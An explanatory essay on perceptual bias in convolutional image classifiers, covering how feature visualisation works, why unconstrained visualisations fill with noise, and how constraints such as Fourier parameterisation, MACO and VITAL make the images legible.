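# Perceptual bias in convolutional neural networks: what feature visualisations show about the features image classifiers rely on

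## Convolutional classifiers and the idea of perceptual bias

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and outputs a label for what is in it. Through the 2010s the most successful classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which compute their output by sliding small learned filters over an image, layer after layer. When a CNN outputs "tabby cat", it could be relying on the animal's outline, its striped fur, a certain mix of browns and greys, or the sofa under the cat. The label alone does not show which of these properties the classifier used, or whether a person would have used the same ones.

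In 2020, Fabian Offert and Peter Bell, writing on the border between computer science and visual studies, used the term "perceptual bias" for the gap between how people expect a convolutional neural network (CNN) to represent images and how it actually does. Understanding the term requires knowing how a CNN works, and the mechanics are simple enough to work through by hand.

### From pixels to a label

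A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, with 0 for black and 255 for white. Convolution lays a small grid of weights, the filter, over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Then the filter moves along and does the same again with the same weights. Take a filter $F$ for vertical edges and a strip of image $P$ that is dark on the left and light on the right:

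$$F=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad P=\begin{bmatrix}20&20&20&200&200&200\\20&20&20&200&200&200\\20&20&20&200&200&200\end{bmatrix}$$

In the leftmost position, the filter covers three columns of 20s. Each row gives −20 + 0 + 20 = 0, so the sum is 0. One pixel to the right, it covers columns of 20, 20 and 200. Each row gives −20 + 0 + 200 = 180, and the three rows together give 540. The next position also gives 540, and the last, over three columns of 200s, gives 0. The output is therefore 0, 540, 540, 0. The filter outputs 0 over flat areas, whatever their brightness, and a large number at the edge.

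CNNs usually pass this output through a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A light-to-dark edge would give −540 in the middle positions, which the rectifier turns into 0. So this filter responds only to dark-to-light edges, and detecting both kinds requires a second filter with the signs reversed.

Many networks then apply pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window. The first three outputs above are 0, 540, 540, and their maximum is 540. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, they become 0, 0, 540, and the maximum is still 540. Pooling therefore makes the output less sensitive to small shifts, but it loses a little information about where the edge lies. The stride is how many positions a filter or pooling window moves at a time, and a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the output.

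Training sets the weights of a CNN, so nobody has to write them by hand as we just did. Each layer applies many filters to the same input, and each filter produces its own grid of numbers, called a channel. We use *unit* to mean one channel of a layer, that is, one learned filter applied at every position (much of the literature says "neuron"). A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs at one position for a given image. A colour photograph enters the network as three channels, for red, green and blue, and later filters take the channels of the layer below as input. A 3×3 filter on top of a layer with 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, so it can combine an edge in one corner with a patch of blue in another.

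InceptionV1 is the most important network for this subject. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) described it under the name GoogLeNet, after it had won that year's ImageNet classification contest. It has only about 10,000 units, and researchers have used feature visualisation, which optimises an image until it strongly activates a chosen unit, to study them more closely than those of any other classifier. Its first five layers are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, which contain 1,056 units in total. The "conv2d" layers are ordinary convolutions. The "mixed" layers run filters of several sizes side by side on the same input and stack the results. For example, mixed3a has 64 units with 1×1 filters, 128 with 3×3, 32 with 5×5, and 32 more that follow a pooling step.

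At the far end of the network there remains a 7×7 grid with 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel over the 49 positions, and a last layer turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 scores, one per class, by weighted sums. If $z_c$ is the score of class $c$, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

The averaging discards where in the grid a channel was active. The classifier may still use how the parts of an object are arranged, because a single unit this deep in the network can depend on the whole image.

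ImageNet, the source of the training pictures, is a collection of about 14 million photographs from the internet. The contest used a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. For each training image, the network computes a probability for every class, and a loss measures how far these are from the correct answer. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, which is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Szegedy and colleagues recommended training on random crops covering 8% to 100% of the picture's area, so a small crop from a picture of a dog may show little besides fur.

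GoogLeNet, the winning entry in the 2014 ImageNet classification challenge, averaged seven networks over 144 crops of each test image. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 6.67% of images, compared with 10.07% for one network with one crop. These were good results for 2014, but they don't show which features the networks relied on. The training loss depends only on the probability of the right label, so any property that raises this probability on the training photographs will lower the loss, whether or not a person would consider it part of the object.

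### How much of the image a unit can depend on

Some limits on what a unit can respond to follow from the architecture alone, before any training. The *receptive field* of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect its activation at one position. In conv2d0, with its 7×7 filters, that region is 7 pixels wide. Further up it grows, since each filter covers several positions of the layer below and each of those covers a region of its own. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a closed formula for the width $r$ after $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has kernel size (filter width) $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

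$$r = 1+(k_1-1)+s_1(k_2-1)+s_1s_2(k_3-1)+\dots+s_1s_2\cdots s_{L-1}(k_L-1)$$

Each layer increases the receptive field size by its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. Pooling layers follow the same rule, with the window width as the kernel size. If a network has parallel branches that are aligned, the widest path determines the size.

For InceptionV1 the sum starts at 1 + 6 = 7. The first convolution has stride 2, so the 3-wide pooling window after it adds 2 × 2 = 4, bringing the width to 11. The pooling also has stride 2, so the product of the strides is now 4. The 1×1 filters of conv2d1 add nothing. The 3×3 filters of conv2d2 add 2 × 4 = 8, giving 19, and a second pooling adds another 8, giving 27. Neighbouring positions are now 8 pixels apart in the image, so a 5×5 filter in mixed3a adds 4 × 8 = 32.

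| Step | Kernel size and stride | Units | Receptive field (pixels wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7, stride 2 | 64 | 7 |
| pooling | 3×3, stride 2 | – | 11 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1, stride 1 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3, stride 1 | 192 | 19 |
| pooling | 3×3, stride 2 | – | 27 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling | 256 | 27 to 59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling | 480 | 59 to 91 |

The input image is 224 pixels wide, but the activation of a unit in conv2d2 depends only on a square 19 pixels wide. The layer's 192 units can therefore respond only to small local patterns, and none can represent the outline of a dog that fills the frame. This restriction is gone two modules after mixed3b. The same sum gives a width of 171 pixels for mixed4a and 235 for mixed4b, which is wider than the image.

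These widths are upper bounds. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field reach the unit by more paths than pixels at the rim, and Araujo and colleagues note that measurements of influence show a bell shape that peaks in the middle. A unit that could depend on all 59 pixels may in practice depend mostly on the middle ones. The architecture therefore restricts the early layers to small patterns, and it allows the later layers to use large ones without ensuring that they do.

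### Perceptual topology and perceptual bias

Countless functions give the right label for every training image but disagree on other images, so a learning algorithm needs some further basis for choosing among them. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an *inductive bias* as what allows a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another independently of the data it has observed. Someone who fits a straight line to a scatter of points has chosen such a bias, because the result will be a straight line whatever the points are. The paper names two inductive biases of convolutional layers. Locality means that a filter combines only neighbouring positions, and translation invariance means that it applies the same weights everywhere. The edge filter above shows both. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner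 without any inductive bias could not generalise at all.

Offert and Bell build on this notion by defining the *perceptual topology* of a machine vision system as the set of inductive biases that determine how it can represent the visual world. *Perceptual bias* is the difference between how we reasonably expect the system to see and its actual perceptual topology. They hold that this difference is surprisingly large for many commonly used systems.

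Offert and Bell object that critics of machine vision had concentrated on dataset bias, the uneven or loaded way in which a collection of pictures samples the world, and had usually proposed fixing it with more pictures or more diverse ones. They agree that datasets are biased, and give their own examples from ImageNet's classes for fences and sunglasses, but they claim that a second bias would remain after that fix. The receptive fields illustrate this, since adding photographs to ImageNet will never make a conv2d2 unit depend on more than 19 pixels. They add that feature visualisation, a tool for finding out how a network represents images, tends to hide this second bias more as its pictures become more legible.

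The definition compares a system with our expectations of it, and human vision matters only because most of those expectations come from it. The size of a perceptual bias therefore depends partly on the observer. For the same network, the bias is smaller for an engineer who has just worked through the table above than for a newspaper reader. That seems acceptable for a concept about interpretation, but it means that a measured difference between networks and people is a perceptual bias in this sense only if someone expected the network to behave differently.

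The harder problem with the definition is the term "inductive biases". A trained network's behaviour depends on its architecture, its training images and the training method, but the definition mentions only what the system brings to the data. Offert and Bell count a preference for texture over shape among the inductive biases of CNNs. The standard test for this preference shows networks images with the shape of one class and the texture of another. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) used this test on one architecture, ResNet-50, and changed how they trained it. With ordinary training, 19.5% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape. The figure rose to 62.2% when they added colour distortion, blur and noise to the training images, excluded the smallest crops and trained for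 three times as long. They concluded that the preference seems to come from training on ImageNet rather than from the inductive biases of CNNs. Whether ImageNet networks have this preference is disputed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question the standard test, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the claim in its title.

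In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found an even wider spread among 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training. The same share was 0.13 in one network and 0.81 in another, compared with 0.96 for people. If perceptual topology means architecture, it cannot explain this difference, because all 48 networks have the same architecture.

The definition can also be read more broadly. Battaglia and colleagues count data augmentation (altering the training images by cropping, blurring and the like) and the choice of optimisation algorithm as inductive biases, because these also constrain what a network learns. On this reading, Hermann's blur and noise belong to the perceptual topology, and the definition covers much more of what trained networks do, but perceptual bias becomes hard to distinguish from dataset bias. For example, the network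 that scored 0.81 had trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in artistic styles, so that texture no longer revealed the class. Gavrikov and Keuper say this can be seen as an extreme form of augmentation, which would make it part of the system, but it could equally be called a different dataset.

A network can also represent a feature without relying on it to classify images. Offert and Bell's definition of perceptual bias concerns what a network can represent. Hermann and colleagues could extract more information about shape from the later layers of an ImageNet network than its classifications reflected, so a network may represent the outline of the cat and still base its label on the fur.

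## How a feature visualisation is computed, and why it starts as noise

Feature visualisation adjusts the pixels of one image while keeping the network's trained weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced this method as *activation maximisation* in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Their networks were small and not convolutional, but the method works for any network in which one can compute how an activation changes with the input.

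### From random pixels to a strong activation

Let $a(x)$ be the activation of the chosen unit for an image $x$. Erhan and colleagues looked for the image with the highest activation among all images of the same length $\rho$, where length means the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho}a(x)$$

The search goes as follows:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
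2. Run the network on it as far as the chosen unit and read off the activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. Training uses the same calculation (backpropagation) to get gradients for the weights. Here it continues down to the pixels.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Rescale the image to length $\rho$ and return to step 2, until the activation hardly rises any more.

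Step 4 is the update rule, with a step size $\epsilon$ that the researcher picks by trial:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

A simple example is one row of the edge filter, (−1, 0, 1), applied to three pixels. Its activation is $-x_1+x_3$, so the gradient is (−1, 0, 1) for every image. The starting image is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 and activation −0.6. With a step size of 1, adding the gradient gives (−0.4, 0.8, 1), and rescaling to length 1 gives (−0.30, 0.60, 0.75), with activation 1.04. Two more rounds bring the activation to 1.35 and then 1.40. The image is approaching (−0.71, 0, 0.71), where the activation is 1.41.

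For this filter, the search was unnecessary. Among inputs of a fixed length, a weighted sum is largest when the input is proportional to the weights, so the best input is the filter divided by its own length, $\sqrt2$. Without the fixed length, doubling the image would double the activation, and no best image would exist. The visualisation of any first-layer unit is likewise a picture of its filter. The negative value here means "darker than average", since networks often receive images with the average subtracted.

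Deeper units have no such formula. Consider a unit that adds up two rectified edge filters with opposite signs:

$$a(x)=\max(0,\,-x_1+x_3)+\max(0,\,x_1-x_3)$$

It responds to an edge in either direction, so it has two best inputs, (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0, −0.71). From the old starting point (0.6, 0.8, 0), only the second filter's output passes its rectifier. The gradient is now (1, 0, −1), and the search ends at the opposite edge from before. If the outer two pixels start equal, the gradient is zero and the search never moves. A real network contains thousands of rectifiers and pooling windows, and the image determines which of them pass a value on, so the gradient changes as the search alters the image. The search climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest.

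Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for units in the third layer of networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This no longer happened with 20×20 patches, and they doubted that one simple picture could represent a unit for larger images. When the search finds several peaks, they suggest averaging them, keeping the best or showing them all. Averaging looks risky because the average of the two edges above is uniform grey, which gives an activation of 0.

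### Choosing what to maximise

An activation at one position is one of several possible targets. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists five, which differ in what the resulting image can show.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| One position of a unit | A single activation | One copy of the pattern, inside one receptive field |
| A unit | Its activations at all positions | The pattern repeated across the image |
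| A layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in the layer | A mixture of patterns from many units |
| A class score | $z_c$, before the softmax | Patterns that raise the score of class $c$ |
| A class probability | $p_c$, after the softmax | Patterns that favour class $c$ over the other classes |

When the target is a single position in conv2d2, the gradient is zero outside a square 19 pixels wide, so the rest of the image keeps its starting values. Olah and colleagues targeted the whole unit for most of their pictures.

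DeepDream, which Google researchers published in 2015, maximises the squared activations of a whole layer. For a unit with activation $a$, the gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so strongly active units influence the next step more than barely active ones. The procedure therefore amplifies patterns that the starting image already contains faintly. DeepDream is useful for getting an impression of a layer, but the result depends heavily on the starting image and cannot show what any single unit responds to.

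For a class, the obvious target would be its probability, but the score before the softmax usually gives better images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which applied the method to ImageNet classes, gives the standard reason: the probability of a class also rises when the scores of the other classes fall. Suppose three classes all have a score of 2, so each has a probability of 1/3. Raising the first score to 7 gives that class a probability of 0.987. Lowering the other two scores to −3 gives exactly the same probability, with no more evidence for the class than before. Both routes appear in the gradient:

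$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sum on the right pushes the image away from whatever classes currently have a high probability, so the resulting image may mostly show the absence of other things.

Olah and colleagues also found that scores gave better pictures, but they aren't sure why. They suggest that the softmax may be harder to optimise through. This is plausible because the factor $p_c$ in front of the bracket is about 0.001 when 1,000 classes are equally likely, which makes the first steps tiny. However, they saw no improvement when they tried a version of the objective that is usually easier to optimise.

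The score is less suited to showing what separates a class from similar ones. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image with a high score for "hartebeest" is likely to have a high score for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. To see what distinguishes a hartebeest, they recommend using the softmax probability or its logarithm instead. The score is still suited to showing what counts as evidence for a class.

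### Why the images fill with noise

On an ImageNet classifier, the bare method easily raises the activation, but people cannot interpret the picture it produces. Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels and maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The network labelled the result "bell pepper", but people see coloured speckle. Olah and colleagues report that carefully tuning the step size doesn't help. If the optimisation runs long enough, part of the pattern the unit detects in real images tends to appear, but speckle still dominates.

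Speckle of this kind has a high *spatial frequency*, meaning that brightness and colour change from one pixel to the next. Most of the variation in photographs is much more gradual. The objective doesn't require gradual variation, because each pixel is adjusted along its own gradient and doesn't have to be similar to its neighbours.

A faint, disorderly change to an image can raise an activation more than a visible, orderly one, as a rough calculation shows. A 224×224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the activation has a slope of 0.01 with respect to half of them and −0.01 with respect to the other half, in no visible order. Moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation changes each by less than three grey levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale, but together the changes raise the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about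 15. Brightening the whole image by 0.01 would leave the activation unchanged, because the slopes cancel. A real network isn't linear and its slopes aren't all the same size, so these figures are only illustrative.

The same thing happens if the search starts from a photograph. A change that people barely notice can make the classifier label a school bus an "ostrich". Nguyen and colleagues call only these altered photographs *adversarial examples*, and they call the speckle that grows from random pixels a "fooling" example. Olah and colleagues call both adversarial examples, which seems reasonable since the same search produces them.

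Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a related effect in the layer just before the class scores. They changed one photograph until its activations in that layer nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. To a person, the changed photograph still looked almost identical to the original.

### What the noise is evidence of

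Offert and Bell argue that the noisy, unconstrained image may well be the closest possible visualisation of what a unit has learned, and that its illegibility gives a first view of the network's perceptual topology. They connect this illegibility with texture bias, the preference for texture over shape. On this view, the noise looks wrong to us because we expected the network to represent images as we do.

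Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the noise, but they think an important part of it comes from strided convolutions and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example. A 2×2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16×16 image two pixels at a time, and the target is the sum of its outputs. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so in every 2×2 block three pixels get a gradient of 1 and the fourth gets −1. Adding this gradient to the image produces a regular grid. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, so its gradient would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the grid would disappear.

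The first layer of InceptionV1 has the same kind of unevenness. Its filters are 7 pixels wide and have a stride of 2, so neighbouring pixels in a row alternately line up with four and three columns of the filter. Max-pooling adds to the effect because, during backpropagation, it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window, whereas average pooling would share it evenly.

Both explanations predict noise in an ordinary trained classifier, so finding it there doesn't favour either. They also overlap, because stride and pooling are part of the perceptual topology. They differ on whether the noise shows something a unit has learned. If it does, a network with random weights shouldn't produce the same noise, and different training should change it. If the checkerboards are responsible, the noise should appear without any training and fade when the stride or pooling changes.

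In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) studied attribution maps, which mark the pixels of a photograph that influenced a decision. They measured how much of the gradient lies at high frequencies as it travels back through a network. In a ResNet-50, the high-frequency share jumped at each max-pooling step, and an untrained copy showed much the same profile. Average pooling reduced the high frequencies considerably, though some remained, possibly because of the stride. In VGG16, another classifier, max-pooling produced less high-frequency content with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, but going from 2 to 4 made little difference.

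This is good evidence that the architecture alone can put fine patterns into a gradient, but weaker evidence about finished visualisations, which accumulate hundreds or thousands of gradients while the image keeps changing. *Refining activation downsampling with SoftPool* (2021) comes closer to testing finished visualisations by comparing optimised images from two InceptionV3 networks that differ only in their pooling method. The differences are small, but the procedure also includes a mask to remove noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the noise came from pooling.

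Muzellec and colleagues treat the gradient's high frequencies as uninformative. After they filtered these out, the gradient predicted the classifier's response to small changes in the input almost as well as before. I would be careful about applying that conclusion to feature visualisation. The high-frequency part of the gradient is a true slope of the activation, not a calculation error, so moving the image along it raises the activation. Most small changes to an image may barely shift it in those directions, but the optimiser follows them by design.

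The strongest evidence that training matters comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who kept the architecture and changed the training. They compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with *adversarially trained* ones. Adversarial training first alters each training image, within a small radius $\varepsilon$, so as to raise the loss as far as possible, and then adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss:

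$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the change to the image $x$, and $L_\theta$ for the loss given the correct label $y$. The researchers then ran plain activation maximisation on the last layer before the class scores, with no rule to make the images look natural. The ordinary network's images looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. The adversarially trained network's images showed recognisable features, and the same unit gave the same kind of feature from different starting images. The photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained that feature.

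*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a similar contrast for a faster form of adversarial training. Its experiments made large changes to a photograph to move a network's classification towards another class. With the ordinary network, the result was a noisy version of the original, while with the adversarially trained networks it resembled the new class.

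So stride and pooling cannot be the whole explanation, since a ResNet-50 has them however it is trained. A pattern that also occurs in an untrained network can't purely reflect what a unit has learned, either. My best guess is that the architecture supplies fine patterns in the gradient, and training determines how strongly the activation depends on them. Ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to reduce that dependence. Adversarial training penalises it directly, because a small change with a large effect raises the worst-case loss. Offert and Bell deliberately leave retraining aside, since they are interested in classifiers already in use. They are right that the sensitivity of those classifiers is real, wherever it comes from.

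The link between the speckle and texture bias is less certain. The usual tests for texture bias use textures that people can recognise, such as fur, but the speckle is unrecognisable. A network could prefer fur to outlines without being unusually sensitive to pixel-level noise, or the other way round. The 48 ResNet-50 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper compared would make a good test. If noise and texture bias have a common cause, unconstrained images from the networks that rely more on shape should contain less fine speckle. If they don't, the noise needs a separate explanation.

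### Why not just look at photographs?

An easier way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These *dataset examples* are real images, so they avoid the noise. But a photograph contains many things. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, Nguyen and colleagues note, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. An optimised image starts with neither, and optimisation favours only what raises the activation, so this method can separate the cause of the activation from things that often appear alongside it.

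Researchers who use dataset examples must also decide how many to keep and how to combine them, and Erhan and colleagues saw no obvious rule for either. The common choice is to keep the nine images that excite the unit most, but these may all show one kind of thing even if the unit responds to several. The dataset may also lack the image needed to settle what the unit responds to. Optimisation can construct that image without access to the training photographs. Researchers can also use it to answer questions that no dataset was collected for, such as how an image would have to change to excite a second unit as well.

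However, optimisation gives much less information about how a unit responds to ordinary images. It typically returns one extreme image per unit, and different random starts often produce similar results, although later methods can make them more varied. Photographs show the whole range of responses, including moderate and weak ones. This range matters because an activation far above any that a photograph produces may tell us little about how the unit behaves on photographs. The two methods work best as checks on each other. An optimised image suggests what the unit responds to, and real photographs show whether that guess is right.

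Olah and colleagues place both methods on a single scale, from the least to the most constrained. Optimisation with no constraint on the image is at one end and gives noise. The dataset search is at the other, since it amounts to optimisation where the result must be an existing photograph. Almost every published feature visualisation lies between the two.

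## How constraints make the images legible, and what they add

To get a readable picture, researchers add a *constraint*, any rule that steers the search towards more natural images. *Feature Visualization* describes the choice of constraint as a trade-off. A weak constraint may produce an image that has little to do with how the network behaves on photographs, while a strong one produces a realistic image that may contain things that only tend to appear alongside what the unit responds to.

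### Smoothing and moving the image

The mildest constraints act on the speckle directly. A total variation penalty subtracts the differences between neighbouring pixels from the quantity to maximise:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\Big(a(x)-\lambda\sum_{i,j}\big[(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2\big]\Big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search trades for smoothness. Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. For example, a blur might replace each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. One pass turns a row of speckle, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, into a uniform 0.5 (apart from the two ends). It turns a clean edge, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, into 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1, and every further pass widens the edge. Smoothing therefore weakens real edges too, which is a problem when testing whether a unit responds to edges. A bilateral filter preserves edges better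 because it averages mainly over neighbours of similar brightness, but *Feature Visualization* describes this as only a slight improvement.

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) combined blurring with three other rules, which they applied after each gradient step. One shrinks all pixel values slightly, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate. The other two set pixels to zero if their values are small or if they contribute little to the activation, which empties the background. The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by eye. For the class "gorilla", these four combinations give recognisable but very different pictures. The one with the widest blur tends to give coarse patterns, the one without blur gives fine patterns, and one that zeroes half the pixels leaves a few isolated regions. The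 network and the class were the same each time, so the differences came from the settings.

Another common constraint is to move the image randomly during the search and favour images that keep the activation high on average. At each of 2,560 steps, the procedure in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Fine patterns rarely survive this. A one-pixel shift swaps light and dark in stripes with a period of two pixels but barely changes stripes with a period of 40 pixels. A 5-degree rotation moves a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels.

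As a side effect, these movements favour features that tolerate them. Random rotation would make it hard to see that a unit responded only to lines within two degrees of vertical. The movements also greatly reduce activation. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that images optimised for FlexiViT, a vision transformer (a classifier that processes an image as a set of patches), reached a class score of 3.22 with random transformations and 12.4 without them.

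### Searching among waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Each wave has a frequency (its number of cycles across the image), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). In photographs, low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones. The Fourier method in *Feature Visualization* optimises wave coefficients instead of pixels. To account for this difference in strength, it scales the coefficients so that all frequencies start with equal weight in the optimisation.

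Suppose the image contains a wave of frequency $f$ with strength $c_f$, and the search adjusts a coefficient $z_f$ with $c_f=z_f/f$. One step of plain gradient ascent then gives

$$\Delta z_f=\epsilon\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial z_f}=\frac{\epsilon}{f}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial c_f},\qquad \Delta c_f=\frac{\Delta z_f}{f}=\frac{\epsilon}{f^2}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial c_f}$$

The division by $f$ applies twice, once in the gradient and once when the coefficient becomes part of the image. If the activation has the same gradient for two waves, at 1 and 10 cycles per image, the wave at 10 cycles grows 100 times more slowly. The finest horizontal wave in a 224-pixel image, at 112 cycles, grows 12,544 times more slowly than the wave at 1 cycle. The gap is smaller in practice because *Feature Visualization* used the optimiser Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients.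 This largely cancels the division in the gradient, so the wave at 10 cycles grows only about 10 times more slowly.

Colours need separate treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph usually rise and fall together. The method measures these correlations in the training images and searches in coordinates that remove them. To see the effect, take just two colour channels, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Plain gradient ascent in the new coordinates multiplies the original gradient by the correlation matrix:

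$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1.9\\1.9\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.1\\-0.1\end{bmatrix}$$

Brightening both channels is now 19 times faster than raising one and lowering the other. The colours of a finished image therefore partly reflect those of ImageNet photographs. A strong colour contrast that appears despite this bias is better evidence about the unit than a natural-looking tint.

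The method changes how the search moves but rules out no image, so the activation has the same peaks as before. *Feature Visualization* does not settle whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. The activation kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the search had not finished. But the method reduced fine patterns even when the researchers turned off every other constraint. For a search that stops after 2,560 steps, the distinction matters little, because the fine waves have had less chance to grow either way.

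This constraint stops working on newer, deeper classifiers, and Fel and colleagues report that adding more transformations doesn't help. They made Fourier visualisations of all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a vision transformer, averaged their spectra, and found far more energy at high frequencies than in ImageNet photographs. They found no such excess for VGG, an older classifier.

Their own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), replaces the brake with a fixed limit. It sets the magnitude $r$ of every wave to its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

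$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big),\qquad r=\text{average of }|\mathcal{F}(\text{photograph})|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ splits an image into waves and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds them back together. The search can move the waves so that their crests line up into an edge or an eye, but it cannot make the fine waves stronger. It still needs only two random changes, cropping and added noise. MACO also records which parts of the image received the largest gradients during the search and makes the rest transparent.

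Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase, but this doesn't show that the network depends on phase in the same way. MACO's fixed spectrum also rules out some images. An image of only fine stripes, for example, has nearly all its energy at one frequency, so MACO could not produce it even for a unit that responds to nothing else. The researchers acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum, and that their metrics would then give it a worse score.

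One of these metrics is how often other classifiers assign a visualisation to the intended class. For images from a ResNetV2 network, six other classifiers did so for 82% to 97% of MACO images and 20% to 64% of Fourier images. The metric favours features that many classifiers share, so an image that revealed a peculiarity of one network would score badly.

### Constraints taken from real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches a new image to reference images instead of maximising the activation. The reference images are photographs of a class or, for a unit inside the network, the training-image crops that activate it strongly. The method records how the reference images' activations are distributed in each channel of several layers, then adjusts the new image until its distributions match.

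The matching works by rank. Suppose a channel has the activations 9, 0, 8 and 7 at four positions of the new image, and the sorted values from the references are 0, 1, 2 and 9. The largest activation gets the target 9, the second largest 2, the third 1 and the smallest 0, so the targets for the four positions are 9, 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference, here (0 + 0 + 36 + 36)/4 = 18. To lower it, the search keeps one strong copy of the pattern and fades the other two. This explains why VITAL images contain less of the repetition common in other visualisations.

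For inner units, matching alone would also copy the background. If a unit detects beaks and its reference crops often contain grass, channels that respond to grass will be active too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the target unit.

Görgün and colleagues tested the class images by classifying them with both the network that had produced them and CLIP, a separate model trained on images paired with text. For ResNet-50, they compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics.

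| Images | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | – | 69.1% |

Fifty-eight people also rated or described visualisations. When people described a class image in their own words, their answers were closer in meaning to the true label for VITAL's images than for those from the other methods.

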